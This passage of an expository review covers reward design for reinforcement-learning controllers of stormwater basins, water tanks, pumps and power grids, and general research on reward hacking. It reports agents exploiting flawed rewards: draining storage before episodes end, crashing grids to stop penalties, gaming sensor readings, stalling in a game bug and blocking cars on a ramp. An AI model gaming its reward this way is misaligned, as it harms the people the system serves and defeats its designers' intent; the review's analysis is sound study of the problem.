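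The researchers support the local-optimum explanation by saying that the first agent "never once receives a positive reward", which is hard to reconcile with the first formula. That formula gives +1 whenever the outflow is at or below 0.10, and the outflow in their replay keeps returning to zero. They may have meant the average reward over an episode, which they plot for the training period, or the code may differ from the printed formula. A record of the reward at each step would resolve this. The answer matters because an agent that never received +1 would have had little to learn from, whereas one that received it each time the valve closed could have learned to chatter.

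Comparing the agent's return with that of simpler controllers, as for the tank, could distinguish between the two diagnoses. The test would simulate the storm once at each of the 101 fixed valve positions and once with a rule that adjusts the valve to hold 0.10, then score every run with the first reward. If no run scored higher than the chattering episode, the reward would be the more likely cause. The test would take only 102 simulated storms, compared with the 5,000 used to train the first agent.

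Training each agent several times would also help. The study lists eight single-basin agents, apparently one for each combination of reward and basin, so a poor result from an unlucky training run could be mistaken for the effect of a bad reward. All eight agents used deep Q-learning. *Combined Sewer Overflow and flooding Reduction through a Safe Real-Time Control*, a later study, notes that the effects of other reinforcement-learning methods were still unknown.

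The third reward made the flow penalty gradual, added a depth term and removed the separate penalty for flooding, so it is unclear which of these changes led to its success. Abrupt jumps in a reward are not always harmful. When Patel and colleagues trained agents only to keep drinking-water tanks within their limits, a step reward outperformed both a linear and an exponential one. However, a later agent from the same study, whose reward included that step function, also changed its settings too often.

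### Three basins at once

Mullapudi and colleagues next trained one agent to control basins 1, 3 and 4. The agent could open or close each valve by 5% or leave it alone, which made 27 joint actions. Giving each valve 101 positions would have made about a million. The agent's reward was the unweighted sum of separate rewards for each basin.

The first version of this agent had not reached a stable reward after 25,000 episodes, or about 52 days of computing. A second version, with a neural network that rescales the signals between its layers, scored higher but kept moving between local optima. In its best episode, the agent left the valves on basins 1 and 3 between 95% and 100% open and earned its reward by controlling only basin 4, the furthest upstream. Delaying the water there let the lower basins drain first, so they spent less time above the flow limit.

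The researchers found this surprising because their earlier experiment had shown that controlling basin 1 could help. They attributed it mainly to the difficulty of learning. The agent had more states and actions to handle, the effects of its actions took time to travel downstream, and improving a few basins was enough to raise the total.

The reward may also have contributed. The researchers describe it as having practically the same objectives as the third reward, but its constants create a different trade-off. For depths up to 2 metres, the reward for one basin simplifies to:

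r₄ = 1 − 0.5 h − L, where L = 0 if f ≤ 0.10, and L = 10 f if f > 0.10

Above the limit, L is proportional to the flow itself. Suppose a basin has to release 540 cubic metres. At 0.30 cubic metres a second, this takes 30 minutes, and with one-minute steps the flow penalty adds up to 30 × 3 = 90. At 0.15, it takes 60 minutes, and the penalty is still 60 × 1.5 = 90. Reducing the flow therefore doesn't lower the total flow penalty unless the flow falls to 0.10 or below, and holding the water for longer adds to the depth penalty. Under the third reward, reducing the flow from 0.30 to 0.15 would have cut the flow penalty from 60 to 30.

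This calculation leaves out discounting and infiltration, but it may explain why the agent left basin 1 open. The flat outflow of 0.15 that looked good in the single-basin experiment would have earned little or no extra reward here.

Lower flows would still have earned more reward, and they were achievable. The researchers also tested equal filling, a hand-designed method that releases water so that all the basins stay filled to a similar fraction. It kept the outflows below the limit without flooding and outperformed the learned agent. If it also kept the depths below 2 metres, it would probably have scored higher on the agent's own reward, which would suggest that the agent failed to learn, though the reward could also have been at fault.

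The learned agent had some success on storms outside its training. In a test of 70 simulated storms lasting from five minutes to 24 hours, it did about as well as the uncontrolled system when storms were small and short. Its advantage grew in storms that lasted more than two hours and were of a size expected at most once in ten years.

In an earlier simulation, described in *Autonomous Control of Urban Storm Water Networks Using Reinforcement Learning* (2018), team members Mullapudi and Kerkez trained an agent on the same three valves, and it again relied mainly on basin 4. The outflow from basin 1 reached almost twice the limit. They attribute this to equal weights, which let the reward for keeping the other basins within the limit outweigh the penalty at basin 1. They warn that an agent can exploit "loop holes" in a reward, and propose raising the weight on the downstream basin from 1 to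 2.

Equal weights do not fully explain the result. Basin 1 is downstream of the others, so partly closing its valve should not normally reduce their rewards. If doing so lowered the penalty at basin 1, the total reward would rise regardless of the other basins' rewards. A higher weight on basin 1 would matter if the agent had to choose between emptying the upper basins quickly and limiting the flow into basin 1. Otherwise, the agent had probably failed to learn to use basin 1's valve. The 2020 study kept the equal weights.

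### Design advice and later studies

Mullapudi and colleagues draw three pieces of advice from their experiments:

- Define the reward for every combination of state and action, so that it separates desirable behaviour from undesirable behaviour everywhere.
- Make the reward represent a specific hydrological response, and try to anticipate other, harmful responses that would also score well.
- Concentrate on the overall shape of the reward instead of its exact mathematical form.

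The first reward fails the first of these tests because it scores a slight excess of flow the same as a severe one. The researchers have some direct evidence for the third piece of advice. They trained agents on two variants of the third reward, one with exponential terms and one with squared terms. The agents found different strategies, but both kept the outflow close to the limit.

The three-basin reward shows that this advice is not enough by itself. Like the third reward, it penalizes deep water and high flow, but its constants remove the gain from lowering a peak that stays above the limit. Designers who follow the advice still need to calculate how much of one goal the formula trades for another.

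Later work on flooding gives mixed support to the researchers' view that more detailed rewards work better. *Mitigation of Flooding in Stormwater Systems Utilizing Imperfect Forecasting and Sensor Data* (Saliba, Bowes and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier agent that substantially reduced flooding in simulation with a reward based only on total flooding. For their own agent, which controlled three valves in SWMM, Saliba and colleagues tried five rewards for 10,000 training steps each before choosing one. Agents trained on the chosen reward cut flood volume by 70.5% on average compared with valves left fully open, even with errors in the forecasts and sensor readings.

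That reward was meant partly to prevent a policy that put all the flooding in one place, but the printed formula seems to encourage such a policy. It multiplies the square of the total flooding by the average of three terms, one for each pond, and each term rises more and more slowly as flooding at its pond grows. Three units of flooding at one pond give a penalty of about 5.9, while one unit at each of the three ponds gives about 6.6. The code may differ from the printed formula, and the reduction in total flooding does not show where the remaining flooding occurred.

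Mullapudi and colleagues also expected their third reward to transfer directly to other individual basins, but whether it does depends on what each basin is for. Their reward is highest when the basin is empty, whereas Saliba and colleagues aimed to keep their ponds about half full, because real ponds of this kind are not meant to run dry. Kim, Larsen and colleagues, in *Compositional Control Synthesis for Water Management System*, modelled three ponds near Aarhus, Denmark, where deeper water lets more pollution settle. Their formula favours fuller ponds but applies a very large penalty for overflow. An agent trained on Mullapudi and colleagues' reward would drain those ponds and lose much of the treatment they provide.

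The Danish design also limits chatter without a term in the reward. The controller chooses one of three valve settings (closed, half open or fully open) once an hour, so the valve cannot switch every few minutes under any reward function. However, this also slows the controller's response when a storm changes within the hour.

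## Episode ends, sensors and simulators as sources of unintended reward

A reward can cover the right goals with sensible weights and still favour a bad policy because of the training setup. An episode may end before the consequences appear, a sensor may record an outcome that never happened, or the simulator may contain an error that raises the controller's reward. For infrastructure, much of the evidence is calculations and warnings, and the few observed cases come from simulators.

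### Draining the tank before the day ends

The tank starts the day at 3 metres, and customers draw 600 cubic metres over 24 hours. Replacing all of it takes 12 hours of pumping and 240 kilowatt-hours. But the reward penalises the tank level only when it falls below 1 metre, so the agent can take 200 cubic metres from storage and pump for 8 hours instead. The level ends the day at 1 metre, the pump uses 160 kilowatt-hours, and the return rises from −240 to −160.

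One such schedule runs the pump for the first eight hours, which raises the level to 5 metres, and then leaves it off. For the first 16 hours the tank holds at least as much water as it started with, so an operator would see nothing wrong until the evening.

The agent has mostly just postponed using the 80 kilowatt-hours. Refilling the tank to 3 metres the next day takes 16 hours of pumping instead of 12, so the two days together use 480 kilowatt-hours whether or not the agent lets the level fall on the first. If the agent then holds the level near 1 metre, it keeps this one-time saving, but the utility permanently loses 2 metres of reserve. If the pump breaks down, a tank at 3 metres can supply customers for 12 hours, and a tank at 1 metre for only 4. If every episode starts at 3 metres, the agent never experiences the day after it has run the tank down.

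Longer episodes weaken the incentive. The 80 kilowatt-hours are a third of one day's energy but less than 5% of a week's. To act on it, the agent also needs some way to tell that the episode is about to end. In the MathWorks example, episodes last four days and the reward has no term for the final water level, but the agent observes only the current level, not the time. The tank also holds only 280 cubic metres, compared with a daily demand of about 3,720, so even a full tank could replace less than 2% of the water pumped in an episode.

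The conditions in the study by Patel and colleagues are more favourable to draining the tanks. Episodes last one day, the agent that saves energy observes the time, and the published reward has no term for the final water level. The comparison with historical operation does not account for the water left in the tanks, and the largest energy saving was only 0.56%. In the tank example, ending the day with the level about 3 centimetres lower would save the same share of energy, so a fair comparison of small savings has to correct for the final level.

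The incentive is reversed at a drainage station, where leaving water in the canal postpones pumping. In *Reinforcement learning for water system control*, Lambregts (2022) trained a simulated controller for the station at IJmuiden, which moves water from Dutch canals into the North Sea. On two years of test data, the agent kept the water at safe levels but spent about 50% more on energy than model predictive control. This result provides no evidence that the agent saved money by leaving water in the canal.

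### Terminal constraints and the price of stored water

Conventional optimisation has the same problem when a plan covers a fixed period. *Dynamic Energy Management* (2019), a paper on planning power flows, explains that a plan with no rule for its final moment almost always leaves storage empty, because any leftover energy could have replaced some generation. Planners can add a terminal constraint, which specifies how much energy must remain at the end, or a terminal cost, which assigns a value to what remains.

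Pump-scheduling studies constrain the final tank level in several ways. *Polyhedral Relaxations for Optimal Pump Scheduling of Potable Water Distribution Networks* (2022) requires each tank to end with at least as much water as it had at the start. *Optimal Scheduling of Variable Speed Pumps Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2023) fixes the final level at the initial 2.5 metres in its main case and tests targets half a metre above and below that in others. *Concurrent Pump Scheduling and Storage Level Optimization Using Meta-Models and Evolutionary Algorithms* (2017) requires the final level to be within a tolerance of the starting level so that the schedule can repeat the next day. For hydropower reservoirs, *Optimal Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning Addressing Short-Term Constraints* (2019) sets final storage equal to initial storage to stop the model from using up the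 water to avoid paying for thermal power.

A tank's starting level may not be the best level for it to finish at. *Economic Predictive Control with Periodic Horizon for Water Distribution Networks* (Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues, 2023) presents a predictive controller for two pumping stations in Randers, Denmark. The method first calculates the cheapest daily cycle that begins and ends with the same tank levels under average demand. Each hour, the controller then plans to the end of the day, aiming to finish close to the levels in that cycle. In EPANET simulations, the tanks stayed within their limits and the pumps ran mainly when electricity was cheap.

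These are all optimisation methods, in which the solver accepts the final level as a constraint. Ordinary reinforcement learning only maximises reward, so designers often have to express the rule as a reward or penalty at the last step. Replacing each metre of water in the tank takes two hours of pumping, which uses 40 kilowatt-hours. The table shows the return from three schedules under different final rewards.

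| Reward at the end of the day | 8 pump-hours, ends at 1 m | 12 pump-hours, ends at 3 m | 16 pump-hours, ends at 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −160 | −240 | −320 |
| 30 for each metre left | −130 | −150 | −170 |
| 50 for each metre left | −110 | −90 | −70 |
| −50 for each metre short of 3 m | −260 | −240 | −320 |

If water left in the tank at the end is priced at 30 a metre, draining the tank still gives the highest return. At 50, the best policy fills the tank to its upper limit, because each extra metre costs 40 and earns 50. At exactly 40, all three schedules tie. No flat price makes 3 metres the single best final level, but a penalty of more than 40 for each metre below 3 does.

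*Management strategies for hydropower plants a simple dynamic programming approach* (2023) puts a price on any water missing from the dam at the end of the plan. The price is the profit from running the generator at its design speed, ignoring running costs. The plant cannot earn that much from the water in practice, so the best plan always ends with the dam full.

Electricity prices change during the day, which makes the value of stored water harder to calculate. *Two-Stage Dual Dynamic Programming with Application to Nonlinear Hydro Scheduling* (2019) multiplies the energy the water can generate by the average electricity price. For water in an upper reservoir, that energy includes what it can generate when it later leaves the lower reservoir. *DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* (2025) describes "water values", estimates of the future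 revenue from one more unit of stored water, as a softer alternative to a fixed target.

For a battery that trades every day, *Optimal Hour-Ahead Bidding in the Real-Time Electricity Market with Battery Storage* (2014) derives the value of leftover energy from the problem itself. The method first finds the best policy when leftover energy is worth nothing. It then calculates how much each initial storage level is worth under that policy, assigns those values to leftover energy, and solves the problem again. The policy stops changing after enough repetitions, and in an informal test it no longer emptied the battery at the end.

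Forecast errors also carry over into a water price based on the forecast. In a simplified model with one reservoir, *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (2026) proves that a planner who expects too much inflow releases at least as much water in the first period as one with an accurate forecast. Any extra release leaves the reservoir lower for later periods.

Planners can check whether the rule for storage at the end of a plan affects today's decisions. *How long is long enough?* (2024) compares the best plan that ends at the lowest reachable storage level with the best plan that ends at the highest. If both can pass through the same level at some earlier time, the decisions up to that time are also optimal for a problem with no end date.

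Designers can instead protect the store throughout the episode. In the dam environment from Salaorni and colleagues, episodes last a year and the reward includes daily terms for too little water, for overflow and for releasing more than people need. Emptying the reservoir in the last week would therefore lose reward. The tank's penalty for levels below 1 metre works the same way, but it does not protect the water above that level.

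Trading during the day can also cause a plant to miss its end-of-day target. Park, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *Scheduling of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a 100-megawatt plant that pumps water uphill when power is cheap and generates when it is expensive. One agent sells power a day ahead and plans the water level for the end of the day. A second agent trades every five minutes and can undo that plan. The researchers therefore added a fail-safe controller that can replace the agent's actions, rather than relying on reward alone to reach the target.

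None of these studies documents a learned controller draining its storage as the episode ends. The incentive to do so follows from the reward arithmetic, but how often trained agents act on it is unknown.

### When a shutdown pays

In the tank example, the controller receives a penalty of 100 for each hour the level is below 1 metre, and the episode continues. Many simulators instead end the episode after a serious failure, so the controller can avoid further penalties by failing.

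Suppose that each remaining step would cost c, that N steps remain, and that a shutdown ends the episode with a single penalty P. Carrying on gives a return of −cN, and shutting down gives −P. Shutting down is therefore better whenever

P < cN

With discounting, the right-hand side becomes c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), which never exceeds c/(1 − γ), however long the episode.

If the tank's rules change so that the simulator stops the first time the level falls below 1 metre and subtracts 100 once, an agent that never starts the pump earns the highest return. It causes a shutdown in the ninth hour and scores −100. The best policy that lasts the whole day drains the tank and scores −160, while holding the level at 3 metres scores −240.

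A penalty above 160 fixes this for a one-day episode but not for a longer one. Keeping the episode going for a week takes at least 1,600 kilowatt-hours of pumping, even if the tank ends at 1 metre, so the penalty would have to exceed 1,600. Discounting limits how large the penalty must be, because with hourly steps and γ at 0.99, the discounted total for pumping that averages 10 kilowatt-hours an hour is never much more than 1,000.

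The designers could also add 20 to the reward for each hour the system runs, so that no hour of normal operation scores below zero. Never pumping would then earn at most 80, while a full day would earn 240 at a steady 3 metres or 320 with draining. The bonus removes the reason to cause a shutdown, but it does not stop the agent from draining the tank, because every policy that lasts the day receives the same 480 in bonuses.

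### Rewards for keeping a power grid running

Power-grid research must deal with this problem directly, because a blackout ends the episode. Much of this research uses Grid2Op, a free simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. In Grid2Op, the episode also ends if any customer loses supply. Agents typically act every five minutes, often by changing how lines, generators and customers connect within substations.

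Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, warn that an agent with mostly negative rewards may learn to crash the grid early, so that its losses stop growing. They present this as a risk, not as behaviour they observed. Their own reward gives 0 for an invalid action and otherwise compares energy losses with the largest possible loss:

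R = (MaxLoss − Loss) / MaxLoss

MaxLoss is the cost of all the power generated, and Loss is the cost of the part that does not reach customers. The electricity price cancels, so the reward is the fraction of generated power that customers receive, normally between 0 and 1. A blackout needs no separate penalty because the agent loses the positive reward from every remaining step.

Other designers penalize grid collapse. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), a survey of grid controllers, lists rewards for collapse from 0 to −300. Some designs combine a −300 penalty with a bonus of 500 for completing the episode. The simplest design gives 1 for each step survived and 0 for a collapse.

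The size of the penalty matters only if ordinary steps can score below zero. One popular formula depends on ρ, the load on the most heavily used line as a fraction of its limit:

R = 2 − ρ if ρ < 0.95, and R = 2 − 2ρ otherwise

This reward stays positive until a line reaches its limit. At 120% of the limit, the agent loses 0.4 per step. A collapse penalty of 10 therefore equals the loss from 25 such steps, or about two hours of overload, while a penalty of 300 equals the loss from two and a half days. By default, Grid2Op disconnects an overloaded line after a few steps, so overloads rarely last long enough for a blackout to yield more reward than continuing under either penalty.

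Van der Sar and colleagues also compared six reward functions on a simulated grid with 14 substations, training five agents with each. On average, the agents kept the grid running for 84% to 89% of the time steps, compared with 21% when nobody intervened. The researchers conclude that the choice of reward had minimal effect.

That conclusion is weaker for agents trained against an opponent, a program that disconnects lines without warning. When these agents ran the grid without the opponent, survival ranged from 45% to 74%, depending on the reward. Survival was lowest under the reward with the −300 penalty and the 500 bonus, so a harsher penalty for collapse does not reliably produce a safer agent. The experiment also could not show whether agents crash the grid on purpose, because all six rewards are mostly positive in normal operation.

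A survival bonus protects the grid only if it outweighs the other reward terms. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a set of test problems designed with grid operators, gives agents a positive reward for each step survived. It also includes a term for line loads, which can fall to −1, and a cost term that is never above zero. The weights on these terms determine whether a bad step still scores above zero.

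Some of Marchesini and colleagues' test problems also limit the total number of line overloads and forced disconnections in an episode. A grid that collapses early has less time to accumulate them, so a blackout could help an agent stay within the limit. The results do not suggest that agents exploited this. The constrained agents overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained ones, which Marchesini and colleagues suspect is because the constrained agents struggled to learn.

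### Readings and promises that stand in for outcomes

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a simulated garden where an agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered. The plants dry out over time, so the agent has to keep returning to water them. The garden also contains a bucket that blocks the agent's view and makes every tomato appear watered. Agents learned to collect the reward at the bucket while the plants dried out.

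A water network could offer a similar shortcut. If the reward depends on a pressure sensor just upstream of a controllable valve, closing the valve stops the flow and raises the pressure at the sensor, but customers downstream lose their supply. Sensor drift on a live plant can mislead any controller, whereas here the controller's own action makes the reading misleading.

The *Pump Control* example in EPyT-Control, a software package for simulated water networks, calculates its reward from simulated sensor data and gives pressure violations a weight of 0.9. The agent sets pump speeds and cannot close valves. But if the sensors covered only part of the network, it could keep pressure acceptable at the sensors while leaving it too low elsewhere.

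The pump and grid studies do not document a learned controller that games a sensor in this way. Such behavior would have been hard to detect in many of them, because simulations often use the same readings for the reward and the evaluation.

The closest documented case involves a payment rather than a physical sensor. In the electricity market that Park and colleagues simulate, a plant sells power a day ahead and is paid for the quantity sold, whether or not it delivers. It then pays the real-time price for any shortfall. The plant cannot run at very low output, so it stays idle when it receives an order for a small amount of power.

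Suppose a plant's minimum output is 30 megawatts and the agent sells 20 megawatts for one hour at $50 a megawatt-hour. The plant stays idle, and the agent buys the power back at a real-time price of $40. The agent earns 20 × (50 − 40) = $200 without generating any power. A penalty of less than $10 a megawatt-hour on undeliverable power would leave some of that profit. If the real-time price rose above $50, the same sale would lose money.

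In the simulated tests, an agent that relied on such penalties still promised power the plant could not deliver. Park and colleagues compared it with a version whose design blocks undeliverable offers. Over 48 test days, this version's median undeliverable commitment was zero, and it earned $3,313 a day more. The penalised agent's lower earnings make deliberate exploitation less certain. An agent that had learned to profit from promising power it could not deliver should have done well in the market, so part of its behaviour may reflect poor learning.

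### Errors in the simulator

In the video game Riverraid, the player flies a plane along a river. Pan and colleagues trained agents on a version that rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game keeps running, which let them collect the survival reward without flying. Rewarding each step survived removes an agent's reason to crash a power grid, but in this game it rewarded stalling.

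The clearest infrastructure example, again in simulation, is the Norfolk agents that flooded streets to make sediment disappear from the SWMM model. They did this partly because the reward weighted sediment heavily, but the strategy also depended on physics missing from the simulator.

Gaps may be harder to see in simulators that learn from data. Patel and colleagues built their simulator with machine learning, and they warn that errors in such a model can teach an agent misleading patterns. They also found that errors accumulate over a simulated day, so settings taken from historical operation could appear to break the tank limits. An agent searching for high reward may settle on actions whose results the model overestimates, though Patel and colleagues do not report a specific action that exploited an error.

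A known simplification in EPANET could allow the same kind of unintended reward. In its default mode, demand-driven analysis, the user specifies how much water customers take, and the program calculates the pressures needed to deliver it. The simulated customers receive the full amount even where the calculated pressure is too low or negative. EPANET warns about negative pressures, but a training program may ignore the warning. Version 2.2 added a pressure-driven mode, in which customers receive less water as the pressure falls.

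Suppose customers need 20 metres of pressure for full service, and an agent slows a variable-speed pump until they have only 10. The pump uses less electricity because it lifts the water less. In demand-driven mode, the simulated customers still receive all the water they want. In pressure-driven mode, with the usual square-root formula and a minimum pressure of zero, they receive √(10/20), or about 71%, of it.

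A reward that counted only electricity and the share of demand met would therefore favour the slower pump in demand-driven mode. Salaorni and colleagues' reward for the town network includes the share of demand met but no direct pressure term, so it can penalise low pressure only if the simulator reduces deliveries when pressure drops. Hajgató and colleagues include pressure in their reward, which penalises the slower pump in either mode. The pump studies do not document an agent exploiting demand-driven analysis. Designers could test for it by rerunning a trained policy in pressure-driven mode and comparing how much water customers receive.

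## Why a more capable agent can serve the real goal worse

A flawed reward may do little harm while the agent is too limited to exploit it. A larger network, longer training, finer control or better sensors let the agent find more policies, and some of these earn more proxy reward but do worse on the intended objective. Pan and colleagues call the range of policies an agent can effectively search its "optimization power".

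For example, under the tank reward that penalises distance from 3 metres, moving from hourly to 15-minute decisions raises the best return for 12 hours of pumping from −270 to about −248. But achieving the best return then requires at least 24 pump starts a day, compared with at least six under hourly decisions.

A wider search can also find policies that do better on both the reward and the real goal. Whether a more capable agent serves the real goal better or worse depends on the reward and the plant, so researchers have to test it.

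### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

Pan and colleagues tested only in simulation. In the traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among others that follow a standard model of human driving. The cars either merge from a ramp onto a highway or pass through a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to one. The other simulators cover pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the video game Riverraid.

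For each of the nine proxy rewards, the researchers varied the width and depth of the neural networks. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest, depending on the simulator.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy reward | Lowered the intended objective | Abrupt shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
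| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

Four of the five harmful proxies lowered the intended objective abruptly as the networks grew. The four harmless proxies included a penalty for shooting in Riverraid, which did not lower the game score (the intended objective). Larger networks shot less but flew better and survived much longer, so they earned more points by passing checkpoints.

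A larger network is not always a more capable agent, so the researchers also varied three other resources, each in one simulator:

- **Training time.** In Riverraid, with too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the intended objective and then lowered it.
- **Action resolution.** In traffic, the researchers rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. Smaller steps left the proxy reward roughly constant and lowered the intended objective.
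- **Observation quality.** In the pandemic, testing more of the population gave the agent better information. The proxy reward hardly changed, and the intended objective fell slightly.

The Riverraid result makes it harder to count the harmless proxies, because the same flaw is listed as harmless in the network-size comparison. A flawed reward can therefore do no harm when capability increases in one way but do harm when it increases in another. The results for actions and observations are weaker evidence that agents trade the intended objective for proxy reward, because the proxy reward stayed about the same when such a trade should have raised it.

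### Cars that stop on the ramp

The clearest case is the highway merge, where the designers want short commutes but reward the average speed of all the cars:

1. With a small network, the agent's cars merge from the ramp, and traffic on the highway slows slightly to let them in.
2. With a large network, the agent stops its cars on the ramp and keeps them there.
3. The highway traffic no longer slows for merging cars. Because cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp, the average speed rises.
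4. The passengers on the ramp do not arrive, so the average commute gets longer.

An invented example shows how both averages can rise. Suppose there are 20 cars on a kilometre of highway and two on the ramp. If the two merge, all 22 travel at 20 metres a second and take 50 seconds. If the two stop on the ramp, the 20 on the highway speed up to 25 metres a second and take 40 seconds.

| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp cars stop |
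|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 20 m/s | 22.7 m/s |
| Average travel time after ten minutes | 50 s | at least 91 s |

A stopped car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, while its commute time keeps growing. Stopping cars on the ramp works only because the ramp holds few of them. With ten cars there instead of two, stopping them would lower the average speed to 16.7 metres a second, and the agent would get a higher average by letting them merge.

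Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change of strategy a phase transition. They do not establish why it is sudden, but it is plausibly because the policies in between score badly. A car that creeps along the ramp and merges slowly would hold up the highway more than one that merges briskly or one that never merges. The change may also look more sudden than it is, because they tested a limited number of network sizes across a very wide range. Even so, a designer who had tested only small networks would have seen cars merging normally. The researchers conclude that extrapolating from visible trends is not enough to catch reward hacking.

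In the pandemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but it would have been unpopular while few people were visibly ill. In the glucose simulator, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. The extra expense counts as a failure only if cost is the intended objective.

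Later studies have reproduced the ramp-blocking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, started training from a policy that imitates human driving and then rewarded average speed. They measured the intended objective by commute time, where scores closer to zero are better. The human-like policy scored −2,280, and the agents trained on speed had a median of −57,380, about 25 times worse. Agents trained directly on the intended objective reached −930, so the task was learnable.

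Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to test ways of preventing reward hacking, so they chose training settings that would make it occur. Their results therefore confirm that the failure can happen but do not measure how often it would. They also used one network size for each simulator, so they did not retest the effect of size. Their glucose experiment reversed the roles, with health as the intended objective and the cost of insulin in the proxy. Again, the trained policy did much worse than the one it started from.

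*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) lists the same blocked ramp among its test cases, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reuses the traffic and pandemic simulators. After Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues corrected the proxy rewards using comparisons between pairs of runs, longer training did no harm in the traffic or pandemic simulations but eventually made the glucose policy worse.

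### Why correlation did not prevent the failures

Reward hacking can occur even when a proxy usually rises and falls with the intended objective. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two over 30 runs of a policy, first when training was less than 1% complete and again when the agent earned its highest proxy reward. In most cases, the correlation was strongly positive at both points, though lower at the second, and reward hacking still occurred. The exception was the merge with average speed as the reward, where the correlation was negative.

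Correlation across runs of one policy mostly reflects how hard each run was. It does not show what happens when the policy changes. Suppose the tank's operators mark each day's operation out of ten, and compare a policy that holds the level near 3 metres with one that lets it drain to 1 metre:

| Daily demand | Hold: return | Hold: operators' mark | Drain: return | Drain: operators' mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
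| 500 m³ | −200 | 8 | −120 | 4 |
| 600 m³ | −240 | 7 | −160 | 3 |
| 700 m³ | −280 | 6 | −200 | 2 |

High demand increases electricity use and leaves the operators less satisfied, so within each policy the return and the operators' marks are perfectly correlated across days. But draining the tank raises each day's return by 80 and lowers the operators' marks by four, so an agent that maximises the return will drain it.

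Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to an ordinary "base" policy. The proxy must correlate with the intended objective in the situations that policy encounters, and hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy does worse on the intended objective than the base policy. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, and human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. Training leads the agent to do so, and the correlation between speed and commute time breaks down.

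They found a positive correlation for the merge when comparing individual moments of human-like driving, whereas Pan and colleagues found a negative one when comparing whole runs of learned policies. A designer could therefore have judged average speed to be a good or a bad proxy, depending on which kind of driving supplied the data.

### When two rewards can never be hacked

Correlation allows exceptions, so a designer might want a stricter guarantee that raising the proxy can never lower the intended objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examine when such a guarantee is possible. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

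J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning just the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2. The proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair because they rank these two policies in opposite orders.

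If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no fixed choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower for the owner. This is no longer true if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time, at random, averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 for the owner, while one that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both.

According to the theorem, a pair of rewards is unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if both rewards rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. A proxy that cannot be hacked must therefore rank policies exactly as the intended objective does, or be useless for training.

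The result holds because a policy's return depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each state. If small changes to the policy can shift those frequencies in any direction, and the two returns do not increase fastest in the same direction, some small shift raises one return and lowers the other. This is still true among policies that score well on the proxy, because small shifts remain possible within that group. Skalse and colleagues prove the result for systems with a finite number of states and actions, so it would apply to the tank if the water level were rounded to the nearest centimetre.

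The guarantee becomes possible again when the list of policies is finite. For any reward and any finite list of policies that do not all behave identically, there is another useful reward that is unhackable with respect to the first but does not rank the policies identically. An engineer choosing among a dozen threshold rules for a pump could therefore have a simplified reward that is safe for those rules. The theorem does not guarantee that the engineer's own formula is safe, but with so few rules it is easy to check by comparing every pair.

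Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict because it counts any reversal, however small or unlikely. It also counts policies that training is unlikely to find because they score badly on the proxy, even though they score well on the intended objective. Under this definition, even the traffic reward whose penalty for acceleration is too small, but harmlessly so, is almost certainly hackable. The theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking, but it does not predict that an agent will hack a given reward.

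### Goodhart's law and early stopping

Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies one form of this, in which optimising a proxy first improves performance on the intended objective and then worsens it.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" tested whether optimising a proxy reward more strongly can eventually make the intended objective worse. The experiments used small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated systems with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of rewards at random, used one as the intended objective, and blended the two to make proxies at various distances from it. They then varied how strongly the policy favoured actions that score well on the proxy over random ones. As this preference grew stronger,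 performance on the intended objective rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. The rate could be higher or lower for proxies designed by engineers, since these rewards were random.

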